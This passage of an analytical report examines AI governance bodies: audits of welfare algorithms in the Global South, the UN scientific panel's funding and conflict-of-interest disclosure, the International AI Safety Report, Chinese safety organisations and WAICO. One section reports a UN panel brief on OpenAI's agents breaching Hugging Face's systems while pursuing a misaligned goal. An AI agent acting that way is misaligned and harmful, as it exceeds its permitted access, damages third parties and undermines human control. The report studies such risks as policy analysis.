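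### Neglect of systems already in use

A new institute also has to decide what to test. In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard argued that existing institutes examine the wrong systems for the Global South. The institutes study the most advanced models and dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Governments in Latin America alone have at least 234 known algorithms in areas such as welfare, health and policing. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of deployed systems published in ten years.

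The paper's best example is a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. Eticas, the audit organisation behind the paper, examined it in 2019 and 2020. The model used data about 3.9 million children and scored highly for ranking them by risk, at 0.94 out of 1. But it actually predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, and it missed about a quarter of the children who did.

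The headline score did not show this because such separations are rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated from their families. The model would flag the 5,000 with the highest scores, which would include roughly 220 of the 300 and miss the other 80. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean "94% accurate" might wrongly assume that a child without a flag was safe. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of its training data.

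None of the institutes appears to have a mandate to examine a system like this. The American agreements cover tests of models after release, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it says that the institutes' mandates include no monitoring after deployment. But those tests concern general-purpose models from a few large companies, so the paper's main criticism still holds.

Institutes in rich countries have the same gap in their work, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that those countries also have other forms of scrutiny. Britain, for example, had 524 firms selling AI assurance services in 2024. Concentrating on advanced models may therefore make sense for Britain's institute but not for one in a country where nobody else checks AI. Frontier risks still matter to poorer countries, since an AI-assisted cyberattack can cross any border. But a small institute could probably contribute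 more new knowledge by auditing its own government's welfare software than by repeating tests already done in London.

The paper wrongly describes the *International AI Safety Report* as the network's first report. Governments commissioned that report at the 2023 summit, and its interim version came out in May 2024, six months before the network existed. The confusion may come from the British institute having provided the report's secretariat. The error has little effect on the paper's argument, which depends on what the institutes are set up to examine.

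Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and other funders to require independent audits of the AI they pay for. They have an interest in this proposal. The paper discloses that Eticas carries out such audits and that Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Their evidence still supports the proposal. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of a Brazilian system that predicts when hospital patients will get worse, and the published report showed that the system often underestimated the risk for younger women.

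Funding an audit is not enough if the funder can keep it secret. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare model in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it, so the public cannot check whether anyone fixed the model. Eticas assumes the model is still scoring children.

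## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI answers to the whole United Nations, whereas a national institute answers to one government, which can redirect it or hold back its reports. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve as individuals rather than as delegates. They summarise existing research for governments, many of which have little AI expertise of their own, but don't test models. The panel has a much wider membership than the network of AI safety institutes, but there are disputes over who its members speak for and who pays for their work.

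### What governments let the panel do

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel is to produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a product's safeguard often fails, but not that they should ban the product.

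The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. Independence includes the freedom to choose questions, and governments excluded one of the most important questions before the panel had any members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seemed to overlook this limit when he was asked about the use of AI in Gaza. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he said he hoped the panel would help clarify how armed forces were using such technology, which its mandate does not allow.

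Governments gave the panel no budget of its own. The resolution requires the UN to support it "within existing resources" and invites voluntary gifts from states, foundations and companies, which the UN must make public. When a reporter pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund a cause of global interest. The panel therefore relies on donors, as most private AI safety groups do, and the resolution does not bar AI companies from donating.

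Governments can also end the panel, because the General Assembly may decide at a review in 2027 whether to continue it. If the panel's first two reports offended enough governments, it could lose its mandate before its members' terms end in February 2029.

Within these limits, the panel has a good deal of freedom. Its *FAQ* says that the UN will not review or approve its findings. The General Assembly hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year and can give its views but has no right to change the text.

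### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

The UN held an open call in September and October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. The criteria included expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by geography and gender. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

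No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June limited only nationality. The affiliation limit, added later, prevents a company with offices in ten countries from supplying ten members.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* raises concerns that the limit of two could exclude world-class talent and still let powerful states quietly influence appointments. The first concern seems minor because there were 65 applicants for each seat. The second is more serious because the resolution required Guterres to give "due consideration" to government nominees.

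The General Assembly approved the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technology. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, she also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

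The panel cannot set or recommend rules, so the complaint about regulation is mistaken. China and Russia have three seats between them and no veto over the text, though the fear of authoritarian influence is understandable. The complaint about transparency is fairer. The UN has published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its FAQ omits how reviewers weighed expertise against geography and how many of the 40 members were government nominees.

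Ukraine objected to one person, Russia's nominee Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that he had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". This overstates his position, since he is Sberbank's managing director for "human-centric AI" and does not run the bank. But he also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, so Ukraine had reason to doubt that he could ignore the Russian government's wishes.

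### Counting by country, workplace and employer

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives each member's country and a short biography. The table sorts members by listed country, then by the location of their main job.

| Region | Members by listed country | Members by place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 11 |
| Asia, including Türkiye and the Middle East | 12 | 8 |
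| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear from the biography | 0 | 6 |

One of the six unclear cases is Maria Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. The biographies of the other five do not show where they work.

Africa loses the most members when they are counted by where they work. Of the eight members listed under African countries, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia works in Kenya, but for Microsoft. Only Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala clearly have their main jobs at African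 institutions.

Members who work abroad can still contribute to research at home. Bissyandé, for instance, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

Of the panel's 40 members, 18 (45%) come from Global South countries, counting China but not Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye or the United Arab Emirates. At least six of the 18 work in Europe or North America, and excluding them leaves at most 12 members, or 30%. Even 30% is three times the Global South's share of the network of AI safety institutes.

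The United States gains the most when members are counted by where they work instead of by nationality. Two members are American, and Germany and China also have two each, but seven members work in the United States. Three more, Tadesse, Joëlle Barral and Maximilian Nickel, work for American-owned companies, in Barral's case from Paris. At least ten members, a quarter of the panel, work in the United States or for an American company. American institutions employ more of the panel than those of any other country, although the American government tried to stop the appointments.

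Five members work for large companies: Barral for Google DeepMind, Nickel for Meta, Tadesse for Microsoft, Silvio Savarese for Salesforce and Neznamov for Sberbank. Another five run or co-founded smaller technology businesses, including Marivate. The limit of two members per affiliation works as intended for companies, because none has more than one employee on the panel. Princeton and ETH Zurich have each reached the limit. But there is no limit on the total number of company employees.

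A panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build and use AI. The United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific panels draw on the private sector in ways that avoid conflicts of interest, but deciding how to do this is difficult. In September 2026 the panel published its first brief, on the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents. No panel member works for OpenAI, but Barral and Nickel had a conflict of interest because they work for competitors that could benefit from a harsh account of the breach.

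### The critique from Umeå University

The panel first met in March 2026 and elected Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report warns that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them.

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they complained that readers could not check the panel's independence, but they did not accuse anyone of bias.

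In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind contributions without which it could not have done its work. The report gives no amounts or conditions, and it does not separate money from other help. The amounts matter because the panel would depend on a donor that gave 90% of the total, whereas four equal contributions would leave it much less dependent on any one donor. The resolution requires the UN to make contributions public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that standard.

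The critics also noted that a panel worried about the concentration of power over AI depends for money on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. This is awkward, but poorer governments could not easily have provided the money instead.

Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of the members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts, and members to keep doing so, but it does not require the UN to share these disclosures. The membership list shows that Nickel works for Meta, but not whether a professor on the panel owns shares in Meta or advises it for a fee.

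Their third complaint was that the report obscures disagreement, although the panel's job includes documenting it. The report describes itself as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. A sentence about loss of control that 39 members accepted and one opposed would look the same as a sentence that 22 accepted and 18 opposed. Britain had anticipated this problem at the February vote, when its representative urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

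The critics want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. But a public record could endanger members who live under authoritarian governments and dissent from their government's position. The panel could avoid this by publishing the competing arguments without naming who made them.

The last main complaint was that the report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. There is some truth in this, as the references include a blog post by Google's chief executive, Anthropic's account of a cyberattack that used its model, and a Sberbank group's announcement of its own language model. In some cases the panel had little choice, because only the company has the data, but it could still have marked which claims came from a company with something to gain.

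However, one of the critics' examples is weak. They object to the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, but this estimate appears to be from METR, which takes no money from AI companies.

The critics also overstated how much the report favours frontier AI and catastrophe, which match the research interests of some prominent members, over the harms of existing systems. Three of its eight main findings concern the unequal distribution of AI and of control over it, and the summary discusses abuse images and mental health before catastrophic risks. But the critics are right that the panel should explain how it ranked its topics.

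The panel's report states that the panel had full discretion over the content, and that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. It is therefore wrong to claim that neither the report nor the panel's founding documents address independence from states or industry. Three staff members who help with the drafting answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only for administration. These are real protections against interference by states, but protections against private interests are much harder for outsiders to assess.

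The critics' side also has two relevant interests. Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press published their criticism of a project that the Omidyar Network supports, even though it has received money from the network.

### How other scientific bodies disclose interests

The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* for study panels that allegations of bias may undermine a report "however competent a panel may be". Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with this problem. The last row of the table adds the AI panel.

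| Body | What happens to members' declarations | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The agency puts each person's form in a searchable database | Each member's declared interests, at any time |
| World Health Organization | The organisation discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports | Interests relevant to a particular piece of work |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A standing committee reviews confidential forms | That a committee exists, but not what members declared |
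| UN panel on AI | The UN assesses declarations before nomination, and members must keep them up to date | That members have a duty to disclose |

If a member of each body owned shares in a company whose product the body was about to discuss, a journalist could find this out from the European agency's database. At the World Health Organization, the journalist could learn of it before the meeting. The journalist would have to trust the committee at the IPCC, and the UN officials who assessed the form at the AI panel, without knowing which of the panel's members have agreed to step aside from which subjects.

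The comparison with the European Medicines Agency is a little unfair, since its experts help decide whether a company may sell a drug, while the AI panel decides nothing. But the panel's only power is its credibility, so it has more reason than most to be open. Tucker and colleagues recommend the European model, along with a standing committee and rules on recusal. Publishing the forms would take the UN very little work, because the members have already filled them in.

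The IPCC's committee follows rules agreed by governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that a plenary of all member states sets the IPCC's procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest. The AI resolution did not say who would set the panel's procedures, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. They also did not want the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims, to administer the panel, and preferred to involve several agencies. The office still coordinates the panel's administration, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO.

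### The *Byline Times* investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company itself, because each link needs its own evidence. Several ties of roughly this kind are public. The Omidyar Network Fund supports the panel. The Omidyar Network also sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, and the Future of Life Institute, whose board has included the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn.

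These connections show that a co-chair's institute, one of the panel's donors and an investor's charity work together on AI policy. The public record contains no evidence that any of them changed the panel's reports.

The UN's acknowledgement is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on Bengio's various roles, reports that the UN assessed the candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. An organisation that arranges recusals has accepted that some members have conflicts of interest. The adequacy of the measures matters more, and the public cannot judge that without seeing them.

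There is some evidence that the panel is not lenient towards OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that the company's agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. It also warned that stopping this incident did not show that humans could reliably control AI agents. A panel eager to protect OpenAI's investors would be very unlikely to choose the breach as the subject of its first brief. But an alarming report could also please donors who fear a catastrophe.

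### The International AI Safety Report and its shared chair

The UN panel had a predecessor in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain and which Bengio chaired. The report also summarises research, but it covers only the safety of advanced AI, while the panel also covers benefits and social effects.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
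|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The secretary-general recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair selects writers and senior advisers, while governments nominate an advisory panel |
| Known funding | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no amounts | The British government, including a £720,000 contract with Mila |
| Secretariat | The UN's digital office, with ITU and UNESCO staff | Britain's AI Security Institute |
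| Chair | Bengio and Ressa | Bengio, until at least March 2026 |

Governments had a more direct role in the older report. An early list in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* includes advisers nominated by countries such as Brazil, Chile, China, France, Germany and India, as well as the EU. Some were academics, but Canada sent its chief science adviser and France its national coordinator for AI. Such officials can raise their government's concerns and report the findings back to it, but they are less free than professors to support conclusions their government dislikes.

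The report relied heavily on one country, Britain, and one person, its chair, Bengio. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila the £720,000 contract without competition, citing its "unique relationship" with Bengio. Kahl notes that this made practical sense, because the report needed writers who answered to its chair and Mila could employ them. The government carried out the legally required conflict assessment. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

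Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants. That separation is useful, but an adviser can still help a fund decide which subjects matter and then apply for money to study them. The government did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared and who had stepped aside.

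Kahl asks who checks how Bengio's roles fit together, without accusing him of anything. An official who approves a contract looks at that contract, and the UN looks at its own panel, so each can do its job properly while nobody considers all of an expert's roles together. Kahl makes the modest and sensible proposal that each institution should consider an expert's other posts where they affect the job it is giving that expert.

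The shared chair also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than agreement between panels with different leaders and members. Bengio had authority over the older report's scope and writers, and he now leads the UN panel with Ressa. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the older report's advisory panel, is also a member of the UN panel. Agreement between the reports may reflect strong evidence, but some of it may come from the same people reaching the same conclusions twice. The UN panel's 40 members and elected co-chairs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

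### Independence from states and representation of states

Guterres promised a panel "independent of any government, company, or institution". He also had to make it represent the world's regions. These aims conflict, because the people who can best speak for a country are often those with the closest ties to its government.

The panel's members vary in how independent they are of their governments and how well they can represent their countries. Hoda Heidari is listed under Iran but teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Iranian government probably has little influence over her work, but it might not accept that she represents Iran. Neznamov could report Russian concerns accurately, but he works for a Russian state-owned bank, and Ukraine objected to him because of that connection. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government, which is one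 of the panel's donors. He may know better than anyone what Japan needs from the panel, but he is not independent of the Japanese government in any ordinary sense.

Members who work abroad make the panel less representative but more independent of their home governments. Replacing Dieng, who works at Princeton, with an equally good scientist at a public university in Dakar would represent Senegal better, but it would also give Senegal's government a way to punish a member whose findings it disliked.

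The same conflict affects how a panel approves its text. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Under that procedure, if a draft called a type of welfare algorithm "discriminatory", a country that used it could press for "may produce uneven outcomes". The sentence would be weaker, but the country could not easily disown it after approving it. No government approves the AI panel's text, so the panel can keep "discriminatory", but the country could then dismiss the finding as the opinion of 40 individuals.

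The AI panel is probably right not to require line-by-line approval by 193 governments. The field changes every few months, and such approval would be slow and would give each government a chance to remove an inconvenient finding. But without it, the panel is easier to ignore. The United States, which opposed the panel's appointment, has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the panel. The panel cannot compel the American government or American companies to give it evidence.

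Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argues that such panels lose authority if they neglect either scientific credibility or political legitimacy. The panel could protect both by letting governments comment on a finished draft and publishing their comments beside its replies. A government could then record its objection but not change the finding.

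## Chinese AI safety organisations and international membership

Two of the UN panel's 40 members are Chinese, but China has no seat in the international network of AI safety institutes, even though it publishes more papers on AI safety than any country except the United States. Chinese scientists sign warnings with Western colleagues and help write international reports. They take part in far less joint testing, which would require governments that distrust each other to share sensitive methods. Chinese safety groups depend on their government's approval, so foreign partners have to judge how freely a Chinese researcher can disagree with that government.

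### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, based in Beijing, works on AI safety and governance and connects Chinese researchers with foreign ones. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, a former investment banker. SCAI's conference profile *Brian Tse* (2025) describes Concordia as a "social enterprise", which usually means an organisation that uses business methods for a social purpose. The term does not specify a legal form, so it does not show whether Concordia has owners who could take profits.

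Concordia's staff have roles in several international projects. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng manages Concordia's work with the UN, the global AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. She also writes for the International AI Safety Report. Tse is affiliated with GovAI and used to advise Partnership on AI.

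The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* adds that Tse has advised some of the world's leading AI firms, but does not name them. None of these profiles mentions who funds Concordia. The names of the firms and funders matter to anyone who relies on Concordia's research about AI safety in China, because a group paid to advise a Chinese developer would have a conflict of interest in describing how careful that developer is. Transluce, by comparison, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from employees of OpenAI and of Anthropic.

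### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its website was only in English.

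The coalition was politically useful because the government did not have to choose between the several groups that had been competing to become China's safety institute. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing organisations, so China's structure is less unusual than a comparison with Britain's institute would suggest.

CnAISDA's leading figures have close ties to the government. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is not listed on CnAISDA's website, but she announced the organisation in a newspaper article and wrote that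 it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government supports CnAISDA.

CnAISDA does not test AI models itself, but some of its member institutions do, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some of their tests check for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image, and others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

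The most surprising member of CnAISDA is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry. It supports industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Its role may be administrative, or it may be there to speak for economic development. Either way, its military work gives foreign governments a reason to be careful about what they share.

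CnAISDA's name reflects two aims, safety and development. The English name puts safety first, and the Chinese name reverses the order. Britain's institute has a similar tension, since it belongs to a department that promotes the AI industry.

### What independence can mean where the state must approve

Chinese nonprofits generally need official approval to operate, and university presidents are usually Communist Party officials. The party also has influence inside companies. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* describes how industry alliances help bring party officials and committees into the governance of private firms. One such alliance, guided by the industry ministry, persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign AI safety commitments.

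Dependence on a government is harder to escape than dependence on a donor. An American research group that lost its funding from Coefficient Giving could apply to other donors, but a Chinese group that lost official approval could not seek it from another government.

The American government's testing centre is a fairer comparison for CnAISDA than METR is. The centre's missing reports suggest that a democratic government can also restrict its own experts. But members of Congress could ask publicly about the reports, and former officials could talk to journalists. Chinese researchers have much less protection of this kind.

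A Chinese laboratory's freedom probably depends on what it finds, and its researchers can be fairly independent of a company without being independent of the state. If the laboratory discovers that a popular chatbot helps users make a dangerous chemical, it may depend less on the developer's goodwill than an American evaluator would, because the government wants to prevent this and can order the developer to fix it. But if it finds that police software often misidentifies people, it might never try to publish the result, because doing so would embarrass the government.

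China's leading scientists can speak openly about extreme risks. At a major AI conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has told the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. These warnings no longer contradict official policy, since the party's Politburo spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI in April 2025. A report that criticised a named Chinese company, or the government's own use of AI, would be better evidence of independence.

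Fu's article shows how a national interest can coincide with a safety argument. Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied that open models are easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. The argument is reasonable, but Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so a former Chinese official has an obvious reason to make it. American companies that sell closed models have a similar interest in arguing that open ones are dangerous.

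### Where Chinese researchers take part

Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The participants have published statements warning that misuse of advanced AI, or loss of human control over it, could threaten humanity's existence. Xue signed two of the first three. Scientists can agree on such statements even when their governments are barely talking, but they cannot make commitments on behalf of governments or companies.

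The table shows Chinese participation in five international efforts, based mainly on the account by Singer and colleagues.

| Effort | Chinese participants | Role |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others | Convener and signatories |
| International AI Safety Report | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Kwan Yee Ng | Advisory panel member, senior adviser and writer |
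| UN scientific panel | Two members | Individual experts |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Zhipu AI, later joined by 01.AI and MiniMax | Companies promising to set risk thresholds |
| International network of AI safety institutes | None | None |

A few people hold many of these roles. Zeng sat on the safety report's advisory panel and on an earlier UN advisory body, runs Beijing's institute and helped to build CnAISDA. Counting seats would therefore exaggerate the range of views, as it would with Bengio's many posts. The scientists who travel and publish in English may also worry more about extreme risks than most Chinese researchers do.

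### Why China is outside the network of institutes

DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as China's attempt to gain a place in international discussions on AI safety. American policymakers fear that technical cooperation could help China improve AI with military uses, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research. The US government has also put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations it considers a security risk. An American laboratory would need legal advice before sharing equipment or software with BAAI, even for a safety test.

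Chinese researchers blame these controls for part of the problem. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that some countries use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain a strategic advantage, which leaves less room to cooperate on safety. China has traditionally preferred to work through the UN. CnAISDA's launch document keeps the UN at the centre but also gives safety institutes an active role, so this preference does not rule out joining the network.

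The American concern is strong when a test involves a model with its safeguards removed or detailed knowledge of biological weapons, but much weaker for general testing methods, some of which the network publishes anyway. Singapore, a member of the network, has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The network could invite Chinese institutions to similar exercises without giving them access to all of its members' work.

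Excluding China also affects the two sides differently. Any Western institute can download an open Chinese model and test it without permission, but Chinese institutes cannot examine closed American models as thoroughly, so they must rely more on what American companies and evaluators publish.

### The source of the 7 and 118 figures

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that a few countries dominate AI governance. They report that, in a recent count, only 7 of the UN's 193 members took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives and 118 took part in none.

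The paper was posted as a preprint in November 2026, but it is a report from November 2025, and its footnote cites *Governing AI for Humanity*, which a UN advisory body published in September 2024. The count therefore predates the UN scientific panel. Zeng was a member of the advisory body, according to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025).

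Simon Chesterman, who was the UN body's principal researcher, cites page 9 of the same document in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). He identifies the seven countries as the G7, the group of large, rich democracies, but says that "fully a hundred" others had joined no initiative, which is probably a loose reference to the 118.

The 118 countries that took part in none of the seven initiatives, most of them in the Global South, are better evidence of exclusion than the seven countries that took part in all of them. Some of the best-known AI agreements come from the G7, and if a count includes even one of these, no country outside the G7 can have joined everything. The count covers agreements between governments and does not measure who works for AI safety organisations, or whether countries that joined an initiative had any influence over it.

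The paper has its own problem with representation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who are based in Beijing and Cambridge, led it for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It lists 44 contributing organisations. Only ten are outside China, and at least 14 are companies or parts of companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. All 14 members of the writing group belong to Chinese institutions or the World Internet Conference. Chinese AI companies would benefit from looser export controls, so their part in a paper that criticises those controls is a conflict of interest, though none of this makes the UN's figures wrong.

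The paper supports its argument with the Global Index for AI Safety 2025, which found that 6 of 40 countries had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The index appears to come from Zeng's own research group, so it is weak independent confirmation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China responded to the complaint about exclusion by proposing its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant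 Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO now has 38 founding members but is still being set up. China became the first to ratify the agreement in November 2026, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua.

WAICO has almost four times as many members as the network of safety institutes, so it gives many more governments a formal place. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). But none of the 14 countries named in these official accounts belongs to the G7, so WAICO may become another separate group instead of connecting the existing ones.

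The agreement describes WAICO as independent, but China proposed it and will host it. The official announcements do not give its budget or voting rules, which will largely determine how much influence the other members have. If each country had one vote and China paid 80% of the costs, the other 37 members could outvote China, but they might still hesitate to approve a report criticising a Chinese model. Britain had a similar advantage as the funder of the International AI Safety Report.

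WAICO may also do little safety research. Its agreement mentions safe AI, but China's foreign ministry says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and building the abilities of Global South countries. It could still improve safety by training people to test AI systems in countries with no institute of their own, though the announcements include no such commitment.

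## AI safety groups founded in Africa, India and Latin America

WAICO promises to build AI skills in Global South countries. Researchers there have been founding their own AI safety groups since about 2022. These groups are small, and most of their publicly reported funding comes from Europe and North America. They also disagree about which harms "safety" should cover.

### Training programmes in Nairobi and Cape Town

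The ILINA Program trains African students and recent graduates to do research. It runs a seminar in Nairobi and online, followed by a paid fellowship, and had offered both for two years by early 2024. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Former participants have gone on to other fellowships, including GovAI's.

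In 2024 each ILINA fellow received $3,500 for about three months of work, at 20 hours a week or more. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a later appeal on the charity fundraising site Manifund, ILINA asked for enough money to pay each fellow $12,000 so that it could match other fellowships on catastrophic AI risk. Higher pay could also change who applies, since a graduate supporting a family may be unable to live on $3,500.

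ILINA's research agenda has moved closer to African concerns. In 2024 it covered AI, pandemics and animal welfare, a mixture typical of effective altruism. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* concentrated on existential risk and invited research on how to make Global South governments worry about it more. Governments with more immediate problems, such as a shortage of nurses, might dispute the assumption that they should. The 2026 list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, opens with African policymaking. It also covers the effects of EU law on the Global South and tests of how people could misuse AI in surveillance, censorship or healthcare.

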